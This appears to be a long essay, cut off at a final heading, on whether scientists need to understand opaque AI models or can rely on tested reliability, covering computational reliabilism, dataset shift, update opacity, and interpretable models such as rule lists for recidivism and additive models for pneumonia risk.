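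Events in 2026 provide some evidence that does not depend on Thurston. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain systems of equations, along with a Lean formalization that let a computer check the proof. According to Planet Musings (2026), a collection of science blogs, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, still spent nearly all her time for several weeks studying the proof with colleagues and an AI model, and then gave talks to share her "mental map" of it. The computer check had been available from the start, so she evidently wanted something other than assurance that the proof was correct.

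Some people who work on formal proofs share this priority. In *The concept of proof within the context of machine mathematics*, Paulson (2023) wrote that he and his colleagues had formalised an enormous amount of advanced mathematics but were never satisfied with formalisation alone, and wanted proofs that a mathematician could read without a computer.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Philosophers of science have tried to say what it is that people want when they want to understand. Their theories differ, but several of them describe understanding by what it enables a person to do:

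- Henk de Regt's test is whether scientists can see roughly what a theory implies for a situation without doing the exact calculation.
- Alison Hills expects someone who understands why a thing is so to follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and reach the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons are slightly different.
- Stephen Grimm stresses what-if questions: someone who understands can say how things would have turned out if something had been different.
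- Catherine Elgin adds that people who understand a subject can fit a new claim into the rest of what they accept and use it in further inquiry. They can also work with simplifications that are strictly false, such as a gas whose molecules take up no space.

Suppose a pharmacologist has a model that predicts very accurately, from a molecule's structure, whether it will damage the liver, and she has nothing else to go on. She can report the prediction, but she has no explanation to follow or put in her own words. She cannot look at a new molecule and say roughly what to expect without running the model. She can change one atom in the file and run the model again, which looks like answering a what-if question, but this shows her only how the prediction changes. The actual effect on the liver will change in the same way only if the model has learned what causes the damage, or something that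 stays linked to the cause after the change. She also cannot connect the model's predictions with the rest of what she knows about the liver.

This describes well what the pharmacologist lacks, but it does not show that the understanding has to be human. Avigad, like Freeborn, describes understanding in a way that could apply to neural networks, so perhaps the model understands liver damage. A defender of the view has to add that inquiry is meant to give understanding to the people who conduct it. If the model understood liver damage but could not explain it, she would still not understand it herself.

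Ratti asks for epistemic control, which is less demanding than understanding. Scientists have it to the extent that two conditions hold. *Tracking* means that they can establish that what a method does meets the standards of their field. *Tracing* means that at least some of them can explain, in the field's own terms, how the method arrives at its result. Ratti's example is the polymerase chain reaction, a laboratory technique that copies stretches of DNA. Biologists can check each step against current benchmarks and explain how the final result came about.

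Machine learning can make both conditions harder to meet. A psychiatrist who helps choose the measurements a model uses, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex, can say why they matter. When a network constructs its own measurements from raw images, it may be hard to tell what they are or whether they reflect anything psychiatrists consider relevant. As with Ratti's tumour models, this matters less for sorting than for explaining. The pharmacologist could keep enough control to screen molecules but not enough to explain why some are toxic. The two conditions therefore support the demand for understanding only where explanation is the goal.

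### Answers that work for unknown reasons

Even people who care only about results have reasons to want understanding. In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2022) uses the title phrase for what builds up when people rely on answers they cannot explain. Medicine has long built up such debt. Aspirin, for example, came into use at the end of the nineteenth century, but scientists explained how it works only late in the twentieth. Zittrain, a law and technology scholar, does not think people should have waited. He remarks that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew its mechanism, but he worries about what happens as the debts accumulate.

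One danger is that unexplained answers may interact. If pharmacologists know that two drugs depend on the same liver enzyme, they can predict a harmful interaction before anyone takes both. Without such knowledge they have to test the combinations, and twenty drugs form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more. Machine-learning models may interact in similar ways when one model's output becomes another's input.

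Zittrain illustrates the problem with two booksellers on Amazon in 2011. One always set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other at 127.059% of the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate a $100 book passes $1.7 million in 41 rounds, and the lowest price for a used biology book did reach about that much. Both rules were simple, so the case shows that combining systems nobody has considered together can be dangerous even when neither is opaque. Opacity makes this worse, because anyone who saw the two rules side by side could have predicted the result, and nobody can do that with two large networks.

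People may also fail to notice what they do not understand. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn that scientists who use AI tools may believe they understand more about the world than they do. A scientist may mistake the tool's success for her own understanding of the subject. Researchers in a field may drift towards questions their tools can handle and assume there are no others. Scientists may also treat a tool as free of any point of view, although people chose its data and its task. Messeri and Crockett fear that certain methods and viewpoints will crowd out the rest, making science less innovative and more prone to error.

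Their article is an argument about risks and does not measure how often scientists fall for these illusions. The psychology behind it is plausible, though, since experiments have found that people overrate how well they understand everyday things such as zips until someone asks them to explain how those things work. Scientists could check their own understanding in a similar way. The pharmacologist, for example, could try to answer a few what-if questions before she runs the model and see how well she does.

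### Knowing without understanding

Taken literally, the claim that there is no knowledge without understanding is hard to defend. It implies that a schoolchild who has only a teacher's word that there are infinitely many primes does not know this, and that almost nobody knows that Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

A defender can reply that in these cases somebody does understand, and everyone else relies on that person's understanding. De Toffoli and Duede make a related argument in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians value proofs because they give reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle one can check the proof alone. Nobody can do this if the proof is too long to read. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that even Levent Alpöge, who proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's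 Claude in November 2026, conceded that his own summary of some parts "might make zero sense".

The difference raised in the reply is real, but it does not make the literal claim true. For most of a century nobody understood how aspirin relieved pain, but it would be strange to say that nobody knew that it did. That knowledge rested on aspirin's observed effects, and knowledge of a theorem whose proof nobody has read can rest on a computer check. Thurston himself allowed for "knowledge that the theorem is true" in cases where people still wanted to understand the proof. His point was about the aim of mathematics, and the view is much stronger as the claim that people may know an answer is right and still lack the understanding they set out to find.

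Much of the remaining dispute is about words. Suppose that "knowing that" something is so requires only a true belief from a reliable source, and that "understanding" it means having the abilities listed above. Then both sides can agree that mathematicians who trusted the Lean check on the Navier–Stokes proof knew the result, and that few, if any, of them understood it. De Toffoli and Duede would still not use the word "solution". Others would say that the problem was solved and the proof not yet understood, but they would be describing the same situation.

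Defining the terms does not settle whether a field can keep advancing if people stop understanding its results. Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that it cannot, but in his day people had to prove the next theorem. If AI systems can build on proofs that no person has read, they may keep proving theorems after human mathematicians can no longer follow the work. The case for understanding would then depend less on its usefulness for research and more on its value to the people who have it. Collas (2026) already values understanding in this way, calling theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its product.

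Conferences also have to decide what to reward. A computer check of the proof is enough if they only want true theorems, but they have to ask for more if they want understanding. Planet Musings reports that STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video recording with each submission, partly to filter out AI-generated papers that offer little insight.

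## The view that tested reliability is enough for trust

A doctor who consults a diagnostic model wants the right diagnosis. If the model gives it often enough, she may not mind that nobody can explain how. Some philosophers defend this attitude by applying reliabilism to computers.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, call their version of this view computational reliabilism and apply it to simulations. They hold that someone is justified in believing a result if they believe it because a reliable simulation produced it. A simulation is reliable if it tends to give a high proportion of true results. They borrow an example from Alvin Goldman, the philosopher who developed reliabilism. After a good espresso, the next cup is more likely to be good if the machine is reliable than if a bad machine made the first one by luck.

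Goldman thought that people could be justified without knowing whether their method was reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter on this point and want researchers to have reasons for trusting both the method and the checks they ran on it. This requirement excludes Mr Truetemp, who had accurate thoughts about the temperature but no idea whether to rely on them. But the checks then need checks of their own, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. In practice it probably ends, as it does for a microscope, at methods that nobody currently has reason to doubt.

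Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended the view to medicine. They imagine a system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that if it reliably gets doses right, staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right, even though they cannot follow the calculation. They doubt that software that explains dose-AI would remove the problem, because that software is another algorithm and staff would need grounds for trusting it too. They still count transparency as one useful sign of reliability among others.

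### Evidence that a method is reliable

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence. Suppose a hospital wants to use a neural network to check photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes.

The hospital would start with verification and validation. Verification means checking that the program carries out the intended calculation, for example that it loads the photographs without distorting the colours. Validation means comparing the results with the world. Eye specialists would grade several thousand photographs the network has never processed, and the hospital would count how often the network disagrees with them. Verification achieves less here than it does for a simulation, because a simulation has equations it is supposed to solve, whereas nobody wrote down the function the network is supposed to compute.

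Robustness analysis means checking whether different models agree. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one that followed individual people and one that followed populations linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the second predicted an epidemic 5 to 10% larger. Because the simulations differed in many other ways, their agreement supports the predicted timing. The hospital could similarly compare several networks with different layouts, but networks trained on the same photographs might share a fault.

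Researchers can also look at the track record of the techniques they use, including the failures. In the 1980s, software errors caused the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) mentions its inadequate testing, cryptic error messages and lack of backup safety mechanisms, all of which competent engineers now try to avoid. The hospital would want to know how similar networks had performed elsewhere and what had gone wrong.

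Finally, experts judge which photographs belong in the test, which errors matter and whether the results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge rather weak evidence on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic, but Durán and Jongsma give it special weight in medicine. Local experts can also discover that a system works well in one place but not in another. Durán calls such a system *locally* reliable. Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for advising on cancer treatment, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' best judgement.

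There is no formula for combining the four. Two hospitals with the same evidence could reasonably disagree about whether it is enough.

### High accuracy without grounds for belief

Durán's later work puts more emphasis on what accuracy leaves out. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people wanted for or convicted of crimes from people who were not. The network scored 0.954 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested the original result did not come from memorising noise. Changing the network's layout made little difference. Wu and Zhang announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

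Durán thinks nobody is justified on this basis in believing that someone is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and the network has no connection to any established knowledge about them. He now sorts the signs of reliability into three types: technical performance, use of the relevant science, and scrutiny by a wider community through debate, trials and replication. He considers good technical performance necessary but not sufficient.

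A reliabilist probably cannot say this. A network that did pick out offenders among new people would be reliable, even if nobody could explain its success. The simpler reliabilist reply is that Wu and Zhang validated their network poorly. The photographs of the two groups came from different sources, so the network may have relied on differences between the sources, and a test on photographs taken in the same way could have exposed this. On that reading, background science matters because it helps people choose better tests. If Durán would require background science even for a model that passed every test, he is asking for some of the understanding that reliabilism was meant to make unnecessary.

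### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Medicine offers a strong precedent for relying on results without an explanation. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors had prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. With both lithium and aspirin, they relied on evidence that patients got better.

London adds that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, on the theory that this made cancer less likely to return, until a series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because more of these people were developing cancer and dying than in the comparison group. Roughly nine in ten drugs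 that enter development are never approved for any use, and most of them were also based on a theory.

London concludes that where people's knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing deserves more weight than explanation. A general preference for simpler but less accurate models would leave some patients undiagnosed. He wants regulators to approve a model for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific conditions, and to keep checking it afterwards.

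One objection is that a lithium tablet bought today contains the same compound as the tablets tested in trials, while a developer can replace a model overnight. This is a good reason to control updates, but a hospital can freeze one version of a model so that it stays as fixed as the drug.

London notes that patients in trials often differ from patients in ordinary clinics, but doctors know a fair amount about which differences matter for a drug, such as weight and kidney function. A network's output might change with the make of camera, and knowing about the human body would not warn a doctor of that. This difference between drugs and networks is harder to remove than the previous one. The precedent of drugs therefore supports relying on a tested model without an explanation, but gives less support for extending the test results to new conditions.

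### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

The reliability a model needs also depends on what people do with its output. The philosopher Eamon Duede applies an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists arrive at a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. A hypothesis can come from anywhere, even a dream, if the later evidence for it is good.

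One of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers trained a network to predict one property of a knot from several others, and examined which inputs most affected its predictions. This led mathematicians to conjecture a relationship, which they corrected and then proved. The proof does not depend on the network, so the network's opacity is no reason to doubt the theorem.

Drug discovery can work the same way. In early 2020 researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and it pointed them to baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Some doctors warned that the drug might weaken patients' defences against viruses, but clinical trials later found that it reduced deaths. BenevolentAI had much medical knowledge built in. Durán imagines a version without any, and argues that researchers should not believe its suggestion until they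 have fitted it into what they know about the disease and tested it in trials. The suggestion could still be worth testing, because even a system that was right about only one drug in twenty, too few for its suggestions to be believed untested, could save years of searching.

The retinal network falls on both sides of the distinction. If a specialist examines every patient it flags, a positive result is only a reason to look more closely. But nobody rechecks the photographs it passes as healthy, so its output is the only justification for sending those patients home.

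### What 3,000 tests without an error show

Suppose that specialists check the network on 3,000 photographs, drawn independently and at random from the patients in a screening programme, and find no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero. If the network is wrong about a proportion *p* of such patients, the chance of 3,000 correct results in a row is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

If the error rate *p* were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 photographs would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher error rate the chance would be smaller. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, this limit is 3 divided by the number of tests when none produces an error, so lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 photographs without an error. A single error among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

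All this holds only if new patients are drawn from the same population as the test patients. Suppose 1% of the test patients, 30 out of 3,000, had cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye and blur the photograph. Thirty correct results show only that the error rate for cataract patients is below about 10%. A network that was wrong about 9.5% of them and right about everybody else would have an overall error rate of 0.095%, and would pass the whole test about one time in twenty. If the programme then started visiting nursing homes, and 40% of its patients had cataracts, the same network's error rate would rise fortyfold, to 3.8%.

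Dataset shift is computer scientists' term for a mismatch between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes several possible causes. A hospital may replace its record-keeping software, wealthier people may move into the area, or news of a celebrity's rare illness may bring in many patients who would otherwise have stayed at home.

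The usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data, but this produces a new version that nobody has tested. Hatherley notes that adding data sometimes lowers accuracy. The hospital could test the new version on the same 3,000 photographs, provided that the developers had not used them to adjust it.

Even after a successful retest, experts would still be unable to say why the current version responds to a certain input differently from the previous version. Hatherley calls this problem **update opacity**. A doctor might get different diagnoses for two patients with identical findings, one seen before an update and one after. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better, and she cannot examine the reasons for the change.

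Updates also make users' knowledge of a model's weaknesses out of date. Suppose the old version is wrong about 50 patients in 1,000, nearly all with cataracts, and doctors who know this catch 40 of the errors. The new version is wrong about 30, but the errors follow no pattern the doctors recognise, so the doctors catch only 5. Uncorrected errors rise from 10 to 25, although the model has improved. Hatherley cites research in which people and a system performed worse together after an update, and recovered once the users had adjusted.

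A computational reliabilist can answer that each version needs its own tests, including tests with the people who will use it. That seems right, but the testing takes time. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that when developers retrain a system every few weeks or months, a new version may replace it before anyone has fully reviewed it. The hospital has to balance the risk of keeping an outdated model against the risk of using one it has barely tested.

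### Rare but serious errors

An error rate also doesn't measure how bad the errors are. Humphreys objected that a single grave mistake can destroy trust in a method even if it hardly changes the average. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) illustrates the objection with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had always worked, but it failed on Ariane 5 when a 64-bit number didn't fit into a 16-bit space.

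Durán replies by separating random errors from systematic ones. If engineers run a program again under similar conditions and the error does not return, it was probably random, and they can keep trusting the program. If it does return, some sign of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and they need to find out which. For example, the program NarxCare wrongly flagged a woman as a drug misuser because prescriptions for her pets were listed under her name, a possibility that nobody assessing the program had considered.

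The first part of this reply is of little use for neural networks, because a trained diagnostic network normally gives the same output for the same photograph and so repeats nearly all of its errors. The second part is sensible, but it comes too late for the first patient harmed. Hospitals can do better by deciding in advance which errors are worst and testing for those separately. In eye screening, a missed case can lead to blindness, while a false alarm may require only an extra appointment.

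Durán and Jongsma accept that even a reliable result does not settle what to do. If an algorithm correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection, some doctors will give antibiotics at once, while others will wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the algorithm and think they are putting safety first.

### Relying on people and relying on machines

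Anyone who refuses to rely on reasons they cannot check would have to give up much of modern science. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the whole experiment alone or fully checked everyone else's part, so they had to take their colleagues' word for much of it. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things based on evidence they do not have themselves, or the knower is the community rather than any one person.

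In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen doubts that this covers opaque AI. On a common view of scientific collaboration, scientists rely on colleagues who can be held accountable for their part of the work. If a network is essentially opaque, no colleague understands what it has learned in training and can vouch for it.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, replies that dependence on AI raises no new problem of this kind. Ortmann's example is AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Ortmann argues that scientists need compelling evidence that the network is reliable for the task, and trustworthy researchers who have tested it properly, but do not need to trust the network as they trust a person. The organisers of a competition tested AlphaFold2 by comparing its predictions with shapes that laboratories had measured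 but not yet published, so its developers could not have known the answers.

Duede agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but thinks the justification is philosophically new because it reduces neither to trust in an instrument nor to trust in an expert. Either way, Ortmann seems right that somebody can answer for the tests even if nobody can answer for the network's inner steps, though this supports trust only in the kinds of case that somebody has tested.

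Human experts still have an advantage, because other people can question them. Hatherley considers a case in which a doctor and a model recommend different treatments. Computational reliabilism suggests following the more reliable of the two, but it is often unclear which one that is, and the answer may differ between the general population and a particular group of patients.

Even a clear answer may not help much. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the model is right 96% of the time and the doctor 94%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in about 9.5% of cases, and the model will be right in about 60% of those. Deferring to the model is the better policy, but it will be wrong in about four disagreements out of ten. If the model were a colleague, the doctor could ask what he had seen in the photograph and look for it herself, which might show her who was right this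 time.

Another objection is that people can blame an expert but not a model. Durán and Jongsma answer that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners they do not fully understand, and can do the same with a reliable model.

### Choosing the right tests

Knowing what to test may require understanding. The hospital in the example would count cataract patients separately only if somebody realised that cataracts blur photographs. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, discusses models whose errors look plausible. Such errors are most likely to go unnoticed where scientists have the least background knowledge.

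Telescopes that image black holes collect such sparse data that many images fit them, so astronomers need further assumptions to choose between the images. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can use opaque machine learning for this, but should trust it only where other methods provide independent checks. They are more worried about Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, because astronomers do not fully understand why their simulations of the hot gas around it succeed or fail. A network trained on those simulations could reproduce their faults, and testing it on more of the same simulations would not reveal them.

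Computational reliabilists can accept all this. Testers mainly need to know about eyes, cameras or hot gas, and they can learn about these without following the steps inside the network. But the objection does limit how much assurance testing can give. Testers who know the subject well can check for the weaknesses they think of, and random sampling will catch others if they are common enough. A rare weakness that nobody has thought of can escape both, and may show up only when the model is used on more patients of the kind it gets wrong.

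## The view that important decisions need models people can follow

People who can read a model may find weaknesses that no tester thought to look for. For this reason, some researchers want courts, hospitals and lenders to avoid opaque models wherever a readable one would do the job. The best known of them is Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) objects to the common practice of training a black box and then adding a second program to explain its outputs. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, and one that didn't match would be wrong in some cases. Rudin would rather train a readable model from the start.

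In Rudin's view, what makes a model interpretable depends on the field. For data in tables, an interpretable model usually combines a few variables in a simple way, like the credit score with three weights.

Some of the reasons for this view are practical. COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, does not include how serious the current charge is. A judge who cannot see the formula may not realise she has to allow for this separately. The score also needs more than 130 items of information. If staff enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

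Readable models can also help people improve the data. Rudin worked for years on predicting electrical failures in New York City, including manhole fires, from repair tickets and cable records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But power engineers could read and comment on the simpler models, and their comments helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

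### A three-rule list and COMPAS

Rudin's main example uses records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica had published. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a team that included Rudin, wrote a program called CORELS and used it to predict whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years. It produced lists like this one:

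1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The program looks for the list that makes the following sum as small as possible:

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + 0.005 × (number of rules)

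An extra rule is therefore worth adding only if it lowers the error by at least half a percentage point. There are too many possible lists to try each one, so the program skips whole groups of lists when it can prove that none of them beats the best one found so far. When it stops, it has proved that no other list built from the same conditions does better on the training data by this measure.

The team divided the records into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, if a medium or high score counts as a prediction of arrest. Results varied between tests by much more than this half-point difference, so the lists and COMPAS were about equally accurate.

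The tie is limited evidence about complex models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it seems to be secret rather than complex. Stronger evidence comes from the other comparisons Angelino and colleagues made, with several standard machine-learning methods, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They found no statistically significant differences in accuracy.

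All these methods were wrong about roughly one defendant in three. A readable model is also not necessarily fair. Among defendants who were not arrested again, both COMPAS and the rule lists wrongly flagged a larger share of black people than of white people. A likely reason in the case of the lists is that they use age and past crimes, and black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, against 2.6 for white defendants. Because the lists are readable, people can argue about whether a court should consider these factors without first having to find out whether the score includes them.

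### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). On one set of patients they scored 0.86 (guessing gives 0.5), while logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted factors, scored 0.77.

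Another program in the project learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but the researchers could read its rules, and they found one that linked a history of asthma to a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia.

In the records, asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because they received such good care. Doctors considered them to be in great danger and often sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent them home without the care that was keeping them alive.

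The researchers were sure that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered the risk. They could have fixed this fault, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they could not know what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women had also received prompt treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression. It had learned the same pattern, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

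Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets with a *generalised additive model*, which gives each patient a score of this form:

score = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(heart rate) + …

Training fits a separate curve to each variable, and a doctor can view each curve as a graph. This model had 46 variables and ten further terms for pairs of variables, such as age and cancer. It adds the values from these curves and terms, then converts the total into a probability. A fever above 41.5°C adds about one point or more. One extra point raises a patient's risk from 10% to 23%.

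The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. The team trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The additive model with pairs scored 0.857, ahead of logistic regression (0.843), random forests (0.846) and a boosting method, which builds many small models in sequence to correct earlier errors (0.849). The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model came close to them.

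Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, two patterns the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. If so, the remedy is to delete the condition's term from the model or redraw its curve by hand.

The study poses a problem for anyone who would rely on test scores alone. The asthmatics among the 4,352 test patients had benefited from the same special care, so a model that rated them as low-risk would do well on them, and correcting the fault might lower its score. A reliabilist can reply that the test was the wrong one, because it measured how well the model predicted who dies under present care, while the hospital needed to know who would die without it. That is right, but somebody had to notice the difference, and in this case the researchers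 did so because they could read a rule.

They also needed to know that asthma is dangerous. An equally misleading curve for a new disease, or for a laboratory value that doctors know little about, might look plausible.

### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

It may seem surprising that three rules can match a large model. Rudin's explanation starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noted in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The *Rashomon set* consists of every model *f* whose error is close to that of the best model *f**:

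error(*f*) ≤ error(*f**) + *ε*

where *ε* is a small margin that the researcher chooses.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, show when a Rashomon set must contain simple models. Suppose that for every complex model there is a simple one whose predictions differ from its own by no more than some small amount. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a complex model and every model within that distance of it, then it also contains the simple one. If it contains several such groups of models that do not overlap, it contains several simple models.

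Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that whether the set is that large depends mainly on noise. Two defendants can have identical records, yet only one is arrested again. No model that uses only the records can predict both outcomes correctly, so good models of many kinds reach the same limit on accuracy. A photograph of a chair, by contrast, always shows a chair, so a more complex model can keep getting closer to perfect accuracy.

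Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had reported the same thing in a comment on Breiman's paper. His models performed as well on test data with 27 borrower characteristics as with 36, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman thought this was an exception, while Rudin thinks it is the norm.

The argument gives reason to expect a simple, accurate model for noisy data but does not guarantee one in a given case, because it assumes that neighbouring simple models exist. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) pass on the rule of thumb that if several very different algorithms perform about equally well, a simple model may too.

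The Rashomon effect also creates a problem when equally good models disagree about a person. In three of the ten tests on the Florida data, CORELS produced a slightly longer list, which also predicts arrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with two priors would get "no arrest" from the shorter list and "arrest" from the longer one, though the two lists are about equally good. She could see which rule counted against her, but she would find no good reason in the data for a court to use that list rather than the other.

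### What interpretability costs in accuracy

Studies disagree about how much accuracy readable models lose on data in tables, partly because they test different kinds of readable model. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) found no strict trade-off once they included newer additive models (*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*). The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 tasks from the drug industry, in which opaque models were more accurate but only by a limited margin.

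Large public benchmarks are less favourable, at least to the simplest models. *TabArena* (2025) rates methods the way chess players are rated, by how often each beats the others. The best method had a rating of 1,569 and the best linear model 919, which means the best method should win about 98% of the time. Ratings do not measure the size of the wins, but on average the best method for each dataset had an error about 31% lower than the linear model's. Large networks trained in advance on artificial tables have since become very strong. *TabAbax*, by Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), reports a rating of 1,676 for one of these networks, which put it only 11th out of 99.

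Rudin would object that a linear model is too crude to represent interpretable models. In a linear model, risk has to rise or fall steadily with age, while an additive model lets it fall and then level off. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but it does not support Rudin's stronger claim that complex networks cannot make progress on noisy problems. That claim looks doubtful now that pretrained networks do so well on tabular data.

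The loss in performance from using a readable model also varies a great deal between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1. On one, the best opaque model scored 0.815 and a decision tree 0.787, but on another the scores were 0.638 and 0.448. A neural network designed to be readable scored 0.634 on that second dataset, nearly matching the best opaque model.

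Such results depend on what counts as readable. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the terms of some modern additive models are so jagged that nobody can interpret them or check them against what experts know. Koike restricted the terms for pairs of variables to simple smooth shapes, and on six benchmarks the resulting models were about as accurate as standard additive models without pair terms.

Rudin accepts, however, that enormously complex networks dominate work on images and language. In an image, a rule about a single pixel means nothing. The nearest thing to a readable model for images is a network that Rudin's group built to identify birds. It compares parts of a new photograph, such as the head or throat, with typical examples from training photographs of each species, and bases its answer on how similar they are. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks from which the group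 derived it. But a neural network still computes the similarity, so a person can see which head the network matched but not why it scored the two as similar. For language, no model that a person can follow step by step comes close to a current chatbot at translating a contract or writing a program.

The hospital that wants to screen retinal photographs therefore has few interpretable models to choose from, and London's warning about settling for less accurate models applies to it.

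Rudin has suggested two possible rules for regulators. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. The evidence supports at least the milder rule. Choosing an interpretable model can reduce accuracy by almost nothing on one dataset and by a lot on another, so a court or hospital needs to know the size of the loss on its own data. Vendors currently have little reason to measure it, because a company can charge for each use of a secret score but not for a three-rule model that anyone can copy.

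### Reaching the same goals by other means

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* that the demand for interpretability is misdirected. In Krishnan's view, nobody has defined "interpretable" precisely enough for algorithms, and people mostly want interpretability in order to justify relying on an output, prevent discrimination, or decide what to do when a person and an algorithm disagree. If there are other ways to achieve these things, opacity is not the real problem.

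People can often check a model for problems without being able to follow how it works. ProPublica's journalists compared COMPAS's errors for black and white defendants without seeing the formula. The pneumonia researchers could have entered the same patient into a neural network twice, once with asthma and once without, and compared the predictions. Repeating this for all 46 variables would not have taken long.

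But in a neural network, the effect of asthma may depend on everything else about the patient. Even if all 46 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be about 70 trillion possible patients, and a check on a few thousand could miss the combination that matters. In an additive model without pairs, the asthma term shows asthma's contribution for every patient, and if there are pairs, people can inspect them too. So Krishnan seems right that safe decisions were the goal and readability only a means, but readability was an unusually good means for data like these.

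Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, also judges interpretability by its purposes. For Grote, opacity in medicine is a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients, or for doctors to make good decisions with the model. Researchers can test whether a readable model helps people decide.

### Catching a model's mistakes

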